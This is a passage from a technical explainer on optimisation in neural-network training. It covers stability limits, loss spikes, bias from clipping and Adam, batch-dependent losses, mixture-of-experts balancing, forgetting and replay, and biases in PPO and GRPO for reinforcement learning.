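The loss can fluctuate whether or not a run has reached the edge. At a learning rate of 0.05, x in the two-parabola example never stops moving, although it is far from unstable. To test whether a run is at the edge, Andreyev and Beneventano make the steps larger or the batches smaller partway through. Far from the edge, the fluctuations just get somewhat bigger. At the edge, the change sets off what researchers call a catapult, in which the loss shoots up, the parameters move to a less curved region, and training resumes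 from there.

Catapults also happened without any intervention. The limit applies to an average over batches, but SGD uses one batch at a time. When several unusually sharp batches came up in a row, the steps overshot and the loss surged. Batch sharpness then fell quickly and began to rise slowly towards 2/η again.

### Momentum can make small batches less stable

Most textbooks present momentum as a way to take larger steps safely, and for full gradients it is. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found the opposite for small batches. In their experiments, batch sharpness levelled off at about

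2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones,

with a wide transition in between. For β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.005, these values are 40 and 760, compared with 400 without momentum.

When a full-gradient step overshoots, the next gradient points back, and the two partly cancel in the running sum. That cancellation is what makes larger steps safe. Noise from small batches has no such regular alternation. Each noisy gradient goes on acting for many updates, with a total effect of η(1 + β + β² + …) = η/(1 − β), which for β = 0.9 is ten times the nominal learning rate. With one parameter, Andreyev and colleagues derive the limit exactly:

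1/(largest stable learning rate) = a/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a(1 − β)).

The limits for the two-parabola example are as follows.

| Gradient used at each step | No momentum | Momentum with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both batches | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| One batch, drawn at random | 0.24 | 0.058 |

Changing one setting in mid-training confirmed that the runs were at a stability limit. Raising the learning rate, raising β or cutting the batch size each caused a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled at a lower level. The batch size change is the strongest evidence, because it does not itself alter the training loss or its curvature. Changes in the opposite direction caused no spike and let the curvature grow again until it reached the new limit.

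The experiments cover only image classifiers no larger than a ResNet-18, trained with a squared loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. There is also no proof that batch sharpness itself governs stability for SGD with momentum. Andreyev and colleagues leave Adam and Muon, the optimisers behind most recent language models, to future work.

### Loss spikes in large training runs

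Loss spikes are a familiar problem in language-model training, and expensive if the model doesn't recover. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 of them in the training of Google's 540-billion-parameter model. They came at irregular intervals and despite gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient and can itself bias the average step. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 updates before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, after which the spike didn't come back.

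The PaLM team concluded that a spike occurred only when the model trained on particular batches while its parameters were in a particular state. To test whether bad data alone was the cause, they trained again on the batches from around a spike, starting from a different checkpoint, and no spike occurred.

The two-parabola example can reproduce this pattern with a learning rate of 0.25 and ten A batches in a row. If x starts at 0.6, these batches move it to −2.7 and raise the training loss from 3.6 to 31. The same batches leave x unchanged if it starts at 1. After the spike, ordinary batches usually bring x back. Skipping the ten batches would have prevented the spike, but nothing is wrong with them, and with the learning rate still at 0.25, another such sequence would eventually come along.

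A catapult at the edge of stochastic stability also combines parameters close to instability with an unusual sequence of batches. It may therefore explain some spikes in language models, but the measurements come from much smaller networks and other optimisers. Spikes can also occur without unusual batches. Geiping and colleagues saw them in full-batch training, where every update uses the same images. The loss jumped, quickly returned to its earlier value and then improved further. Gradient clipping made training much more accurate but didn't eliminate the spikes.

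Two 2025 reports on large language models describe more specific causes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, from the Allen Institute for AI, found long stretches of repeated text in batches where spikes occurred, and the team filtered such documents out. The team also changed the model's initial parameters and the way it normalises its internal signals, which made training steadier. *Kimi K2*, from Moonshot AI, traced instability to attention logits, the scores that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In a smaller trial model, these scores grew past 1,000. Moonshot's engineers therefore scaled down the weights that produce them whenever a score exceeded 100, and reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. Without a comparison run, we can't tell how many spikes there would have been if they hadn't scaled the weights.

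Filtering the data removes some of the batches that can set off a spike, while limiting attention scores keeps the parameters out of states in which a batch can do serious damage. PaLM's spikes needed both a particular batch and a particular parameter state, which suggests that either measure can work. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batches also raises the curvature at which training becomes unstable, but this may help only for a while. In Andreyev and colleagues' image classifiers, the curvature grew until it reached the new limit.

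The harm from a spike seems to vary. A catapult can leave a network in a flatter region with no lasting loss of accuracy. In the two outlying PolyPythias runs, the parameters had begun to change oddly long before accuracy fell, so the spikes may have resulted from the problem rather than caused it.

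## When do the steps stop averaging to the training objective?

With small enough steps, SGD follows the average of its updates. That average points down the slope of the training objective as long as the program applies each batch gradient unchanged, each example's loss doesn't depend on the rest of its batch, and every stretch of training contains a fair mix of the data. Practical training often breaks one of these conditions, even on a fixed data set. The run can then settle at the minimum of a different objective, and more steps won't correct it. Reinforcement learning adds biases of its own because the model's behaviour changes the data.

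### Clipping can reverse the average step

Many training programs clip the gradient so that one extreme batch can't throw the parameters far off. Clipping replaces a batch gradient g with

clip(g) = min(1, c/|g|) · g,

which shortens any gradient longer than the threshold c to length c and leaves shorter ones alone. The teams behind GPT-3 and Llama 2 both set c to 1, as Heilman and Mohanty (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*.

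Suppose the gradient for one parameter is +10 in one batch out of ten and −1 in the other nine. The average is (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1, so the parameter should slowly decrease. Clipping at 1 turns the +10 into +1, and the average becomes (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the parameter increases eight times as fast as it should have decreased.

This can't happen with full gradients, because clipping changes only their length, and near a minimum they become too short to clip. The gradient of a single batch can still be long there. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, assume that the variance of the batch gradients is at most σ². They prove that clipped SGD with small steps brings the length of the full gradient down to the order of

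min(σ, σ²/c),

and that in the worst case it gets no lower, however small the steps. Once c is larger than σ, raising the threshold tenfold reduces this limit tenfold. So does a batch ten times as large, because it reduces σ² by the same factor.

In the two-parabola example, clipping at 1 removes the average pull towards x = 0.6 everywhere between x = −2 and x = 0.89. In that range, batch A's slope is below −1 and batch B's is above 1, so the clipped slopes are −1 and 1 and cancel on average. With a small learning rate, x eventually wanders over the whole range, and the average training loss is about 8.7, compared with 3.6 at the best point. The problem disappears if the clipping threshold c is above 3.6, the size of both slopes at x = 0.6. This agrees with a general result in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) that, if the noise has a fixed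 upper limit, the average clipped step still points downhill when the threshold is large enough relative to that noise.

A clipping threshold that adapts to the gradients doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the batch losses are two equally likely parabolas of the same curvature, one with its minimum at 0 and the other at −r. Their average is lowest at −r/2. To the right of 0 the slopes are x and x + r, and clipping at the median cuts the larger one down to x. Every step then moves toward 0, so a run that starts to the right of 0 stops at 0, which minimises only one of the two batch losses.

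Clipping reduces the influence of examples with unusually large gradients. Koloskova and colleagues cite measurements from differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. In those measurements, under-represented classes had larger gradients, so clipping affected them more. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) proposes a remedy called error feedback, which saves the part of the gradient that clipping removes and adds it back in later updates.

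To check for this bias, a practitioner can compute the gradients of many batches at one checkpoint and average them with and without clipping. If the two averages point in clearly different directions, clipping has changed the objective. The batches together must contain many times more data than the gradient noise scale, or noise will hide the difference. Logging the share of clipped updates takes less compute but is less reliable, because clipping only a few updates can still reverse the average direction, as it does in the example with +10 and −1, where one update in ten is clipped.

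### Adam and the rare large gradient

Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of v, the running average of its squared gradients, so a batch with a large gradient also increases the divisor applied to that gradient. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) built an example in which this drives the parameter to the worst possible value.

In this example, the parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and the slopes of successive batches repeat the cycle C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. The average slope is positive, so the best point is x = −1. The example uses Adam without momentum and sets the decay rate β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 for C = 3. Once v has settled into its cycle, the steps, in multiples of the learning rate, are:

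| Slope of the batch | SGD | Adam, β₂ = 0.1 | Adam, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.00 | −1.05 | −1.57 |
| −1 | +1.00 | +0.76 | +0.52 |
| −1 | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.52 |
| Total | −1.00 | +0.68 | −0.52 |

With β₂ = 0.1, Adam shrinks the large gradient to about a third and leaves the small ones almost unchanged, so x moves to +1. Reddi and colleagues prove that for any β₂, and any momentum rate β₁ below √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam doesn't converge to the optimum, even when the batches come in random order. They also found an error in the original Adam paper's convergence proof. Their alternative, AMSGrad, uses the largest v so far to set the divisor, so the divisor can't fall between rare large gradients.

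The last column of the table shows why Adam can still work. With β₂ = 0.999, v hardly changes from one batch to the next, so all three steps have nearly the same divisor and the total has the right sign. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) used this to reply to Reddi and colleagues, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the reply in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*. Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing β₂, but engineers choose β₂ for a problem they already have. For a fixed problem, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β₁ is below √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold. The threshold rises as batches get smaller, in line with the half-life rule that stabilised language-model training at batch size one.

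Convergence here means reaching points where the full gradient is zero, and it requires every batch gradient to be zero there too. Otherwise Adam reaches only a neighbourhood of such points, which shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. The proven threshold also requires 1 − β₂ to be of order 1/n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the data set. For the 447,000 batches of the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run, 1/n⁵ is about 10⁻²⁸, whereas the common β₂ of 0.95 gives a 1 − β₂ of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues don't claim the threshold is tight. Their result is more useful as advice on which way to adjust β₂ than as a guarantee for any particular run.

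Heilman and Mohanty have since strengthened the original objection. For every fixed pair β₁ and β₂, they find a problem on which Adam fails, with slopes no larger than 3, and they extend the result to AdamW and Muon. For Adam, random order again doesn't help. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the problem is again chosen after the settings. Heilman and Mohanty's slopes cycle through 2 + δ, −1, −1, where δ must be small enough for the chosen settings. The average loss at the wrong end is only 2δ/3 higher than at the right end, so the harm in this example may be small.

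Adam can miss the minimum of the training objective even when the task is only to estimate an average. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) study data that take two different values, with the squared distance between the parameter and the data point as the loss. SGD with a suitably decaying learning rate converges to the mean of the data. Adam does so at every batch size only if the data are symmetric, which here means that the two values are equally common. For more general strongly convex losses, and runs that stay bounded, they prove that the error remaining after a long run with large enough batches is at most proportional to (1 − β₂)/b, where b is the batch size. Raising β₂ or enlarging the batch can therefore reduce this remaining error, but lowering the learning rate can't.

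### Rare words as a realistic case

Language models may contain many versions of this counterexample. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the gradient for its logit is p − 1 when that token comes next in the text and p when it doesn't. A rare token therefore produces a tiny positive gradient in most batches and occasionally a much larger negative one. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) points out that Reddi and colleagues' counterexample has the same pattern.

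With SGD, these gradients balance when p equals the token's frequency q. Kar calculates where they balance for Adam without momentum, in a simplified model where the token appears at regular intervals. When these intervals are long and β₂ is close to 1, p settles at approximately

q · κ/(2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β₂)/(qb)

and b is the number of tokens in a batch. The quantity κ compares the gap between appearances with the length of v's memory. At κ = 1, the token gets 77% of the probability it should have, and at κ = 10 only 3%. The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula.

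With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about one in 82,000. With batches of 100 million tokens, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in two billion. The bias should therefore matter more in fine-tuning with small batches than in large pre-training runs.

Kar tested this on a small language model with artificial data whose true probabilities were known. With β₂ = 0.95, rare tokens typically received about 7% of the probability matching their frequency, compared with 94% for β₂ = 0.999. SGD gave them about 80%, a shortfall Kar attributes to unfinished training, but it came closest to the true probabilities overall. The tests ran on an ordinary processor in under two hours, and it is still unknown whether large language models show a measurable effect.

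To check whether Adam's steps still average to the training objective, a practitioner can average the model's predictions over a large sample of training text and compare them with the token frequencies. If the output layer has a learned bias for each token, the two must match wherever the gradient of the objective is zero. Too little training can also make the model underpredict rare tokens, but if raising Adam's β₂ removes the shortfall, Adam was probably the cause.

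### Losses that depend on the rest of the batch

A batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient when the batch objective is an average of losses that each depend on a single example. Some losses instead compare the examples in a batch with one another. *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (2024) points out that the batch gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a different objective, the expected loss over batches of that size. For three common losses, this expected loss depends on the batch size, so enlarging the batch changes the objective as well as reducing the noise.

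Contrastive learning is the standard example. It trains a model to represent images as lists of numbers, so that two altered copies of one image get similar lists and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. SimCLR, one such method, computes a similarity term for each pair of copies. Its loss includes the logarithm of a sum of these terms over the other images in the batch, whereas a global objective would sum over all other images in the data set.

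A batch gives an unbiased estimate of the average contribution to the sum, but not of the logarithm of that average. Suppose that, for one image, half of the other images contribute 1 to the sum and half contribute 9. The average contribution is 5, and its logarithm is 1.61. If each batch contains only one other image, the logarithm is 0 half the time and 2.20 the other half, so it averages 1.10. The gap between 1.10 and 1.61 shrinks as the batch grows.

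*Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) bounds the length of the global objective's gradient under SimCLR. The bound contains a term proportional to 1/√b, where b is the batch size, that more training steps do not remove. The paper's alternative method keeps a running estimate of each image's sum across batches. With batches of 256, it reached 69.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with batches of 8,192. Much of the advantage of SimCLR's very large batches therefore seems to come from a better approximation to the global objective.

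According to *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025), small contrastive batches also distort the representations by pushing different examples in the same batch too far apart, and the distortion grows as the batch shrinks. Choosing batches non-randomly can help. *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (2025) puts examples that are hard to tell apart into the same batch, because these examples contribute most to the global sum.

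Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, also makes the model's output for an image, and therefore the loss, depend on which other images are in the batch. It subtracts the batch's mean from each internal signal and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A signal of 3 becomes 1 in a batch with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but −1 if the mean is 4. After training, the program usually replaces the batch statistics with running averages, so the finished model computes a slightly different function than it did during training.

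Unequal text lengths can cause an averaging error. When a batch doesn't fit into memory, programs use gradient accumulation: they split the batch into micro-batches and combine their gradients before the update. Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens and the other has 900. If the program averages the loss within each and then averages the two results, each token in the short one counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. Dividing the summed loss by all 1,000 tokens gives them equal weight.

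One test can reveal all of these dependences. A practitioner fixes the parameters, turns off other sources of randomness, and computes the gradient of one batch, then splits that batch in several ways and averages the gradients of the parts for each split. The results agree up to rounding if every example has its own separate loss and the same weight. If the results differ by more than that, the grouping of the examples affects the objective.

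### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

The best-measured case comes from mixture-of-experts language models. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little, and the processors that hold the popular ones become a bottleneck. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, a penalty on uneven use. An early version in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) already measured the load over a batch. A common form today is

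N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, with the sum over all N experts,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues noticed in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that most open-source training programs computed this loss separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. A micro-batch holds only a few sequences, often from a single domain such as code. Suppose there are two experts, and the router sends all code to one and all prose to the other, each with probability 1. In a micro-batch of code, f and P are both (1, 0), and the loss is 2, the highest possible value. A micro-batch of prose also gives 2, so the average is 2. If the loss is instead computed over both micro-batches together, f and P are both (½, ½) and the loss is 1, the value for perfect balance.

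To remedy this, Qiu and colleagues share the values of fᵢ between processors before computing the loss. This requires little communication because there is only one number per expert. They trained models of three sizes and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on held-out text.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences in each balance calculation | Perplexity |
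|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → at least 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 |

These differences range from 0.014 to 0.031 in log perplexity. The smallest difference is about twice the variation between seeds that Kim and colleagues found in a much smaller model. Qiu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but all four differences are in the same direction, and perplexity in the smallest model fell steadily as the calculation covered more sequences.

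The experts also became more specialised. With balancing in each micro-batch, tokens from literature were sent to most experts about equally often. Tokens from code and mathematics were sent slightly more often to a few experts, but none of these had a frequency above 0.15. With global balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text shared favoured experts, and hardly any of these were also favoured for code. The evidence is mainly selection frequencies, which don't show what each expert computes.

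The improvement could also have come from the larger sample of tokens, which gives a less noisy estimate of fᵢ. To test this, Qiu and colleagues estimated fᵢ from tokens chosen at random across the whole batch, using no more tokens than one micro-batch contains. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global calculation (8.038) and well below the 8.167 with ordinary micro-batches. So the narrow mix of text in each micro-batch caused the harm, and the number of tokens mattered little. Dividing the weight of the micro-batch penalty by two or eight barely helped.

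Correcting the loss partway through didn't fully undo the effect. A run that switched to global balancing after 10% of training ended at a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for global balancing throughout and 7.383 for micro-batch balancing throughout. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the router's choices become fixed early.

Global balancing made the largest model 5.8% slower to train, mostly because it spread work less evenly across individual processors. Adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. To check whether a model's balancing is too local, a developer can compute the balancing loss over micro-batches and over the global batch, using the same data, and log how often each expert handles code, mathematics and other kinds of text. A large gap between the two losses, together with nearly identical expert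 frequencies in every domain, suggests that it is.

### When similar batches come in a row

Sorted data can stop the steps from averaging to the training objective, even with ordinary SGD and a separate loss for every example. Suppose a run in the two-parabola example uses 100 A batches and then 100 B batches, at a learning rate of 0.05. The A steps bring x to 1, and the B steps take it to −2.98. The training loss ends at 35.6, compared with about 3.8 on average when the program draws batches at random.

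During the B steps, the loss on the current batch falls from 8 to almost zero while the loss on A rises from zero to 71, so tracking only the current batch's loss would miss the rise.

The run ends near B's minimum because later steps erase the effect of earlier ones. Each step again multiplies the remaining effect by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature, so a step's effect lasts for roughly 1/(ηh) steps. For B's curvature of 1, that is 20 steps. SGD in effect averages over the batches in this window, and after 100 B batches in a row, the window contains only B batches.

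Strict alternation between A and B isn't random either, but it works well because any stretch of training as long as the memory contains a fair mix of the two. In this case x moves between 0.58 and 0.77. Shuffling usually provides a fair mix even if nobody knows how the examples differ. A lower learning rate lengthens the memory, but it also slows training. In a network, the memory is shortest along steep directions, so a block of similar batches replaces earlier learning fastest along them.

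Accidental sorting happens easily because many data sets store examples by class, source or date. A practitioner can detect it by logging the mix of classes or sources in each batch and regularly measuring the loss on a fixed random sample of all the training data. If that loss rises while the batch loss falls, and the pattern follows the order of the data, the model is fitting its latest batches at the expense of earlier data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) shows that reordering alone can harm training, even when the data is clean. Order might also affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which the training loss doesn't measure.

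### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Language-model developers often choose to train in sequence, continuing to train a finished model on newer or more specialised text because starting again would cost too much. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), researchers have studied the problem since at least 1989, and the most widely adopted defence is replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new.

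In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), models kept a substantial amount of their earlier factual knowledge when only 10% of the training data was replayed old text. Two ways of choosing that text gave different results at the same percentage, and the paper concludes that replay should cover a wide range of facts.

The two-parabola example suggests why 10% replay can help so much, and when it won't. If a run finishes with A and then trains on B, with A still supplying 10% of the batches, the average slope is zero at x = −1, rather than at −3 without replay. The training loss there is 10 instead of 36. The few A batches have this large effect because A's curvature is nine times B's. If the run instead moves from B to A and replays 10% of B, the resting point shifts only from 1 to 0.95, and B's loss hardly improves. The objective with replay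 also differs from the original one, because it weights old and new data 10 to 90, while shuffling all the data together would give every example the same weight.

Some old examples need more replay than others. *When to Review* (2026) notes that choosing old examples uniformly can waste computation on those the model still handles well and miss those it is likely to forget. It proposes a separate replay schedule for each example, modelled on the spaced repetition that people use to memorise vocabulary.

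*Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting as the increase in loss on old data relative to the original model, and uses this increase to set how much replay to add during training. This method misses forgetting that doesn't raise the loss on the old data still available. When developers lack the original data and use substitute text, the loss tracks the model's abilities less closely, though replay still reduced forgetting in the paper's experiments with such text.

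Average scores can also hide the problem. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites one study that found large losses on individual examples although overall accuracy was stable, and another in which fine-tuned models got worse at following instructions and judging their own confidence. Practitioners therefore need to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on individual examples, and on abilities that the new data don't cover.

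Adam may also contribute to forgetting. If the new text never contains a certain token, the gradient for its logit is small and positive at every step. Under SGD, the logit falls more slowly as the token's probability shrinks. Adam divides a steady gradient by roughly its own size, so the steps stay large however small the gradient becomes. For sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, Kar proves that such a token's logit falls by the same amount at every step.

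Experiments on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters fit this account. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced forgetting to the output weights of tokens that the new data lack. Raising ε, a small constant that Adam adds to its divisor, shrinks the steps wherever gradients are tiny. Raising it for the output layer only removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven of eight settings where training was stable, without making the model worse at learning the new data. Repairing the affected weights after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. For a given base model, counting the tokens in each new data set is enough to rank the data sets by their risk of forgetting before training starts.

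## What happens when the model produces its own training data?

In supervised learning, the data set stays the same as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and the scored actions become the next batch. Each update therefore changes the distribution that later batches come from. Something missing from one batch may not appear in a later one, because the batches aren't drawn from a fixed set of examples.

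Suppose the batch in the two-parabola example depends on x, so that it is A (minimum at 1) when x is above 0 and B (minimum at −3) otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.05, a run that starts at 0.1 uses only A batches and ends at 1, while a run that starts at −0.1 uses only B batches and ends at −3. Both runs bring the loss on their own batches to zero. On an equal mix of A and B, the first run's loss would be 4 and the second's would be 36, but neither run ever gets a batch of the other type.

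### The policy gradient

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy π is the model itself, with parameters θ. A reward is a number that scores an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole response. If a checker marks only the final answer, the return of a response y is a single number R(y), such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected return on a prompt is

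J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y), with the sum over all possible responses y.

Training tries to make J as large as possible, averaged over prompts, so its steps follow the gradient upwards. R(y) doesn't depend on θ, which affects J only through the probabilities. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

The last sum is the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over responses from the current policy, so averaging the same quantity over a few sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate of ∇J. The gradient ∇J is called the policy gradient, and Williams's REINFORCE algorithm (1992) follows this estimate of it.

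Subtracting a baseline from the return R(y) leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response, because Σ π∇log π = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0. The return minus the baseline is called the advantage, and a good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

With fresh samples, the averaging argument still holds, because J is one fixed function of θ and small steps add up to movement along its gradient. The argument fails when the samples come from a different policy. For example, a policy with a single parameter θ might give a right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that ∇log π is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. If every answer earns a reward of 1, the model has nothing to learn from the reward, and fresh samples give an average update of p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. But samples from a policy that is right with probability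 q give an average update of q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p, which moves the model towards the policy that produced the samples.

### PPO: several steps on the same samples

Generating long responses is slow, so engineers often take several steps on one set of samples. After the first step, those samples come from an old policy. Multiplying each response's contribution by the importance ratio, π(y)/π_old(y), restores the correct average, as long as the old policy could have produced every response the new one can. But the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of a response's 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and that response dominates the batch.

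Practical algorithms therefore use a separate ratio for each token. This ratio corrects the probability of the next token but not the probability of the text before it, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the expected return. This approximation is accurate only while the two policies are close.

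Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far they move apart. For a token with ratio r and advantage A, it maximises

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and the old probability was 0.30. If A is positive, the token has no further effect on the gradient once its probability exceeds 0.36. If A is negative, its effect ends below 0.24. Unlike gradient clipping, PPO's clipping removes individual tokens from the average, but it can bias the result too.

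PPO's batch objective depends on both the sampled responses and the old policy that generated them. Its gradient matches the policy gradient at the start, but the two increasingly differ as the model changes. A supervised batch can be reused months later, as in replay, whereas old reinforcement-learning samples give biased gradient estimates unless the probability ratios correct for the change in policy.

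### GRPO: eight answers to one prompt

PPO usually gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict the return, which adds a lot of computation. In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers proposed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no second model. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and each response gets the advantage

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

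For rewards of 0 or 1, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that this equals √((1 − s)/s) for a right answer and −√(s/(1 − s)) for a wrong one, where s is the share of right answers in the group. The values for groups of eight are as follows.

| Right answers out of 8 | R − mean (right, wrong) | GRPO advantage (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, 0 | none, 0 |
| 1 | 0.875, −0.125 | 2.65, −0.38 |
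| 2 | 0.75, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| 7 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 | 0, none | 0, none |

When all eight answers earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the group gives no reward signal. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that programs typically mask or skip these prompts.

*EFRame* (2025) warns that when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, a small second reward, such as a bonus for brevity, determines the advantages. If all eight answers are wrong and the four shortest earn a bonus of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are +1 and −1, so the update is as strong as if four answers had been right.

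### Which prompts count for more?

Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages would give the ordinary policy gradient, scaled by a constant. For groups of eight the constant is 7/8, because each response's own reward is part of the mean. The division changes how much each prompt counts. According to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), a prompt with success rate s has a weight of s(1 − s) without the division and √(s(1 − s)) with it. A prompt with one right answer in eight therefore has 44% of the weight of an evenly split prompt without the division, and 66% with it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the one unusual answer in a group, but the group as a whole still counts for less than an evenly split one.

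*Advantage Shaping* calls GRPO's gradient biased, which is true if the goal is to raise the average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that it is also an unbiased gradient of a different objective. If p is the probability of a right answer to a prompt, REINFORCE maximises the average of p. GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), and training only on the right answers comes close to maximising the average of log p. Raising p from 1% to 2% on one prompt then increases the objective as much as raising it on another from 50% to 51% under REINFORCE, to about 54% under GRPO, and to 100% under log p.

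Small groups weaken this preference for hard prompts, because a small group of answers to a hard prompt rarely includes a right one. With large groups, a small gain at p = 1% counts five times as much as the same gain at p = 50%. With groups of eight, Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives a factor of only 1.4. A simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also found a modest effect. With groups of eight, 17.0% of GRPO's total gradient came from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 14.3% without the division.

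All these objectives have the same optimum if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly. The choice of objective affects the result when the model can't, because improving on some prompts then means doing worse on others. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to the plain success rate.

### Long wrong answers

GRPO is also biased by response length, because it divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in it. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens, so making wrong answers longer reduces the penalty per token. For right answers, the same division favours short ones.

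In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues identified the length bias and the difficulty bias (the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts). They also found the length division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

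Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition mathematics. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two corrections, but the length division should affect response length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and finds that a related method produced longer outputs when it trained on wrong answers as well as right ones.

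Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may also contribute to the growing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning. Their own figures support this only weakly. If the length division had driven the growth, wrong answers should have lengthened more than right ones. R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right answers 4,965, a ratio of 1.65, but the ratio was already 1.67 in the base model, before reinforcement learning. These averages leave out responses that hit the length limit, though, which may hide some of the effect.

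### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

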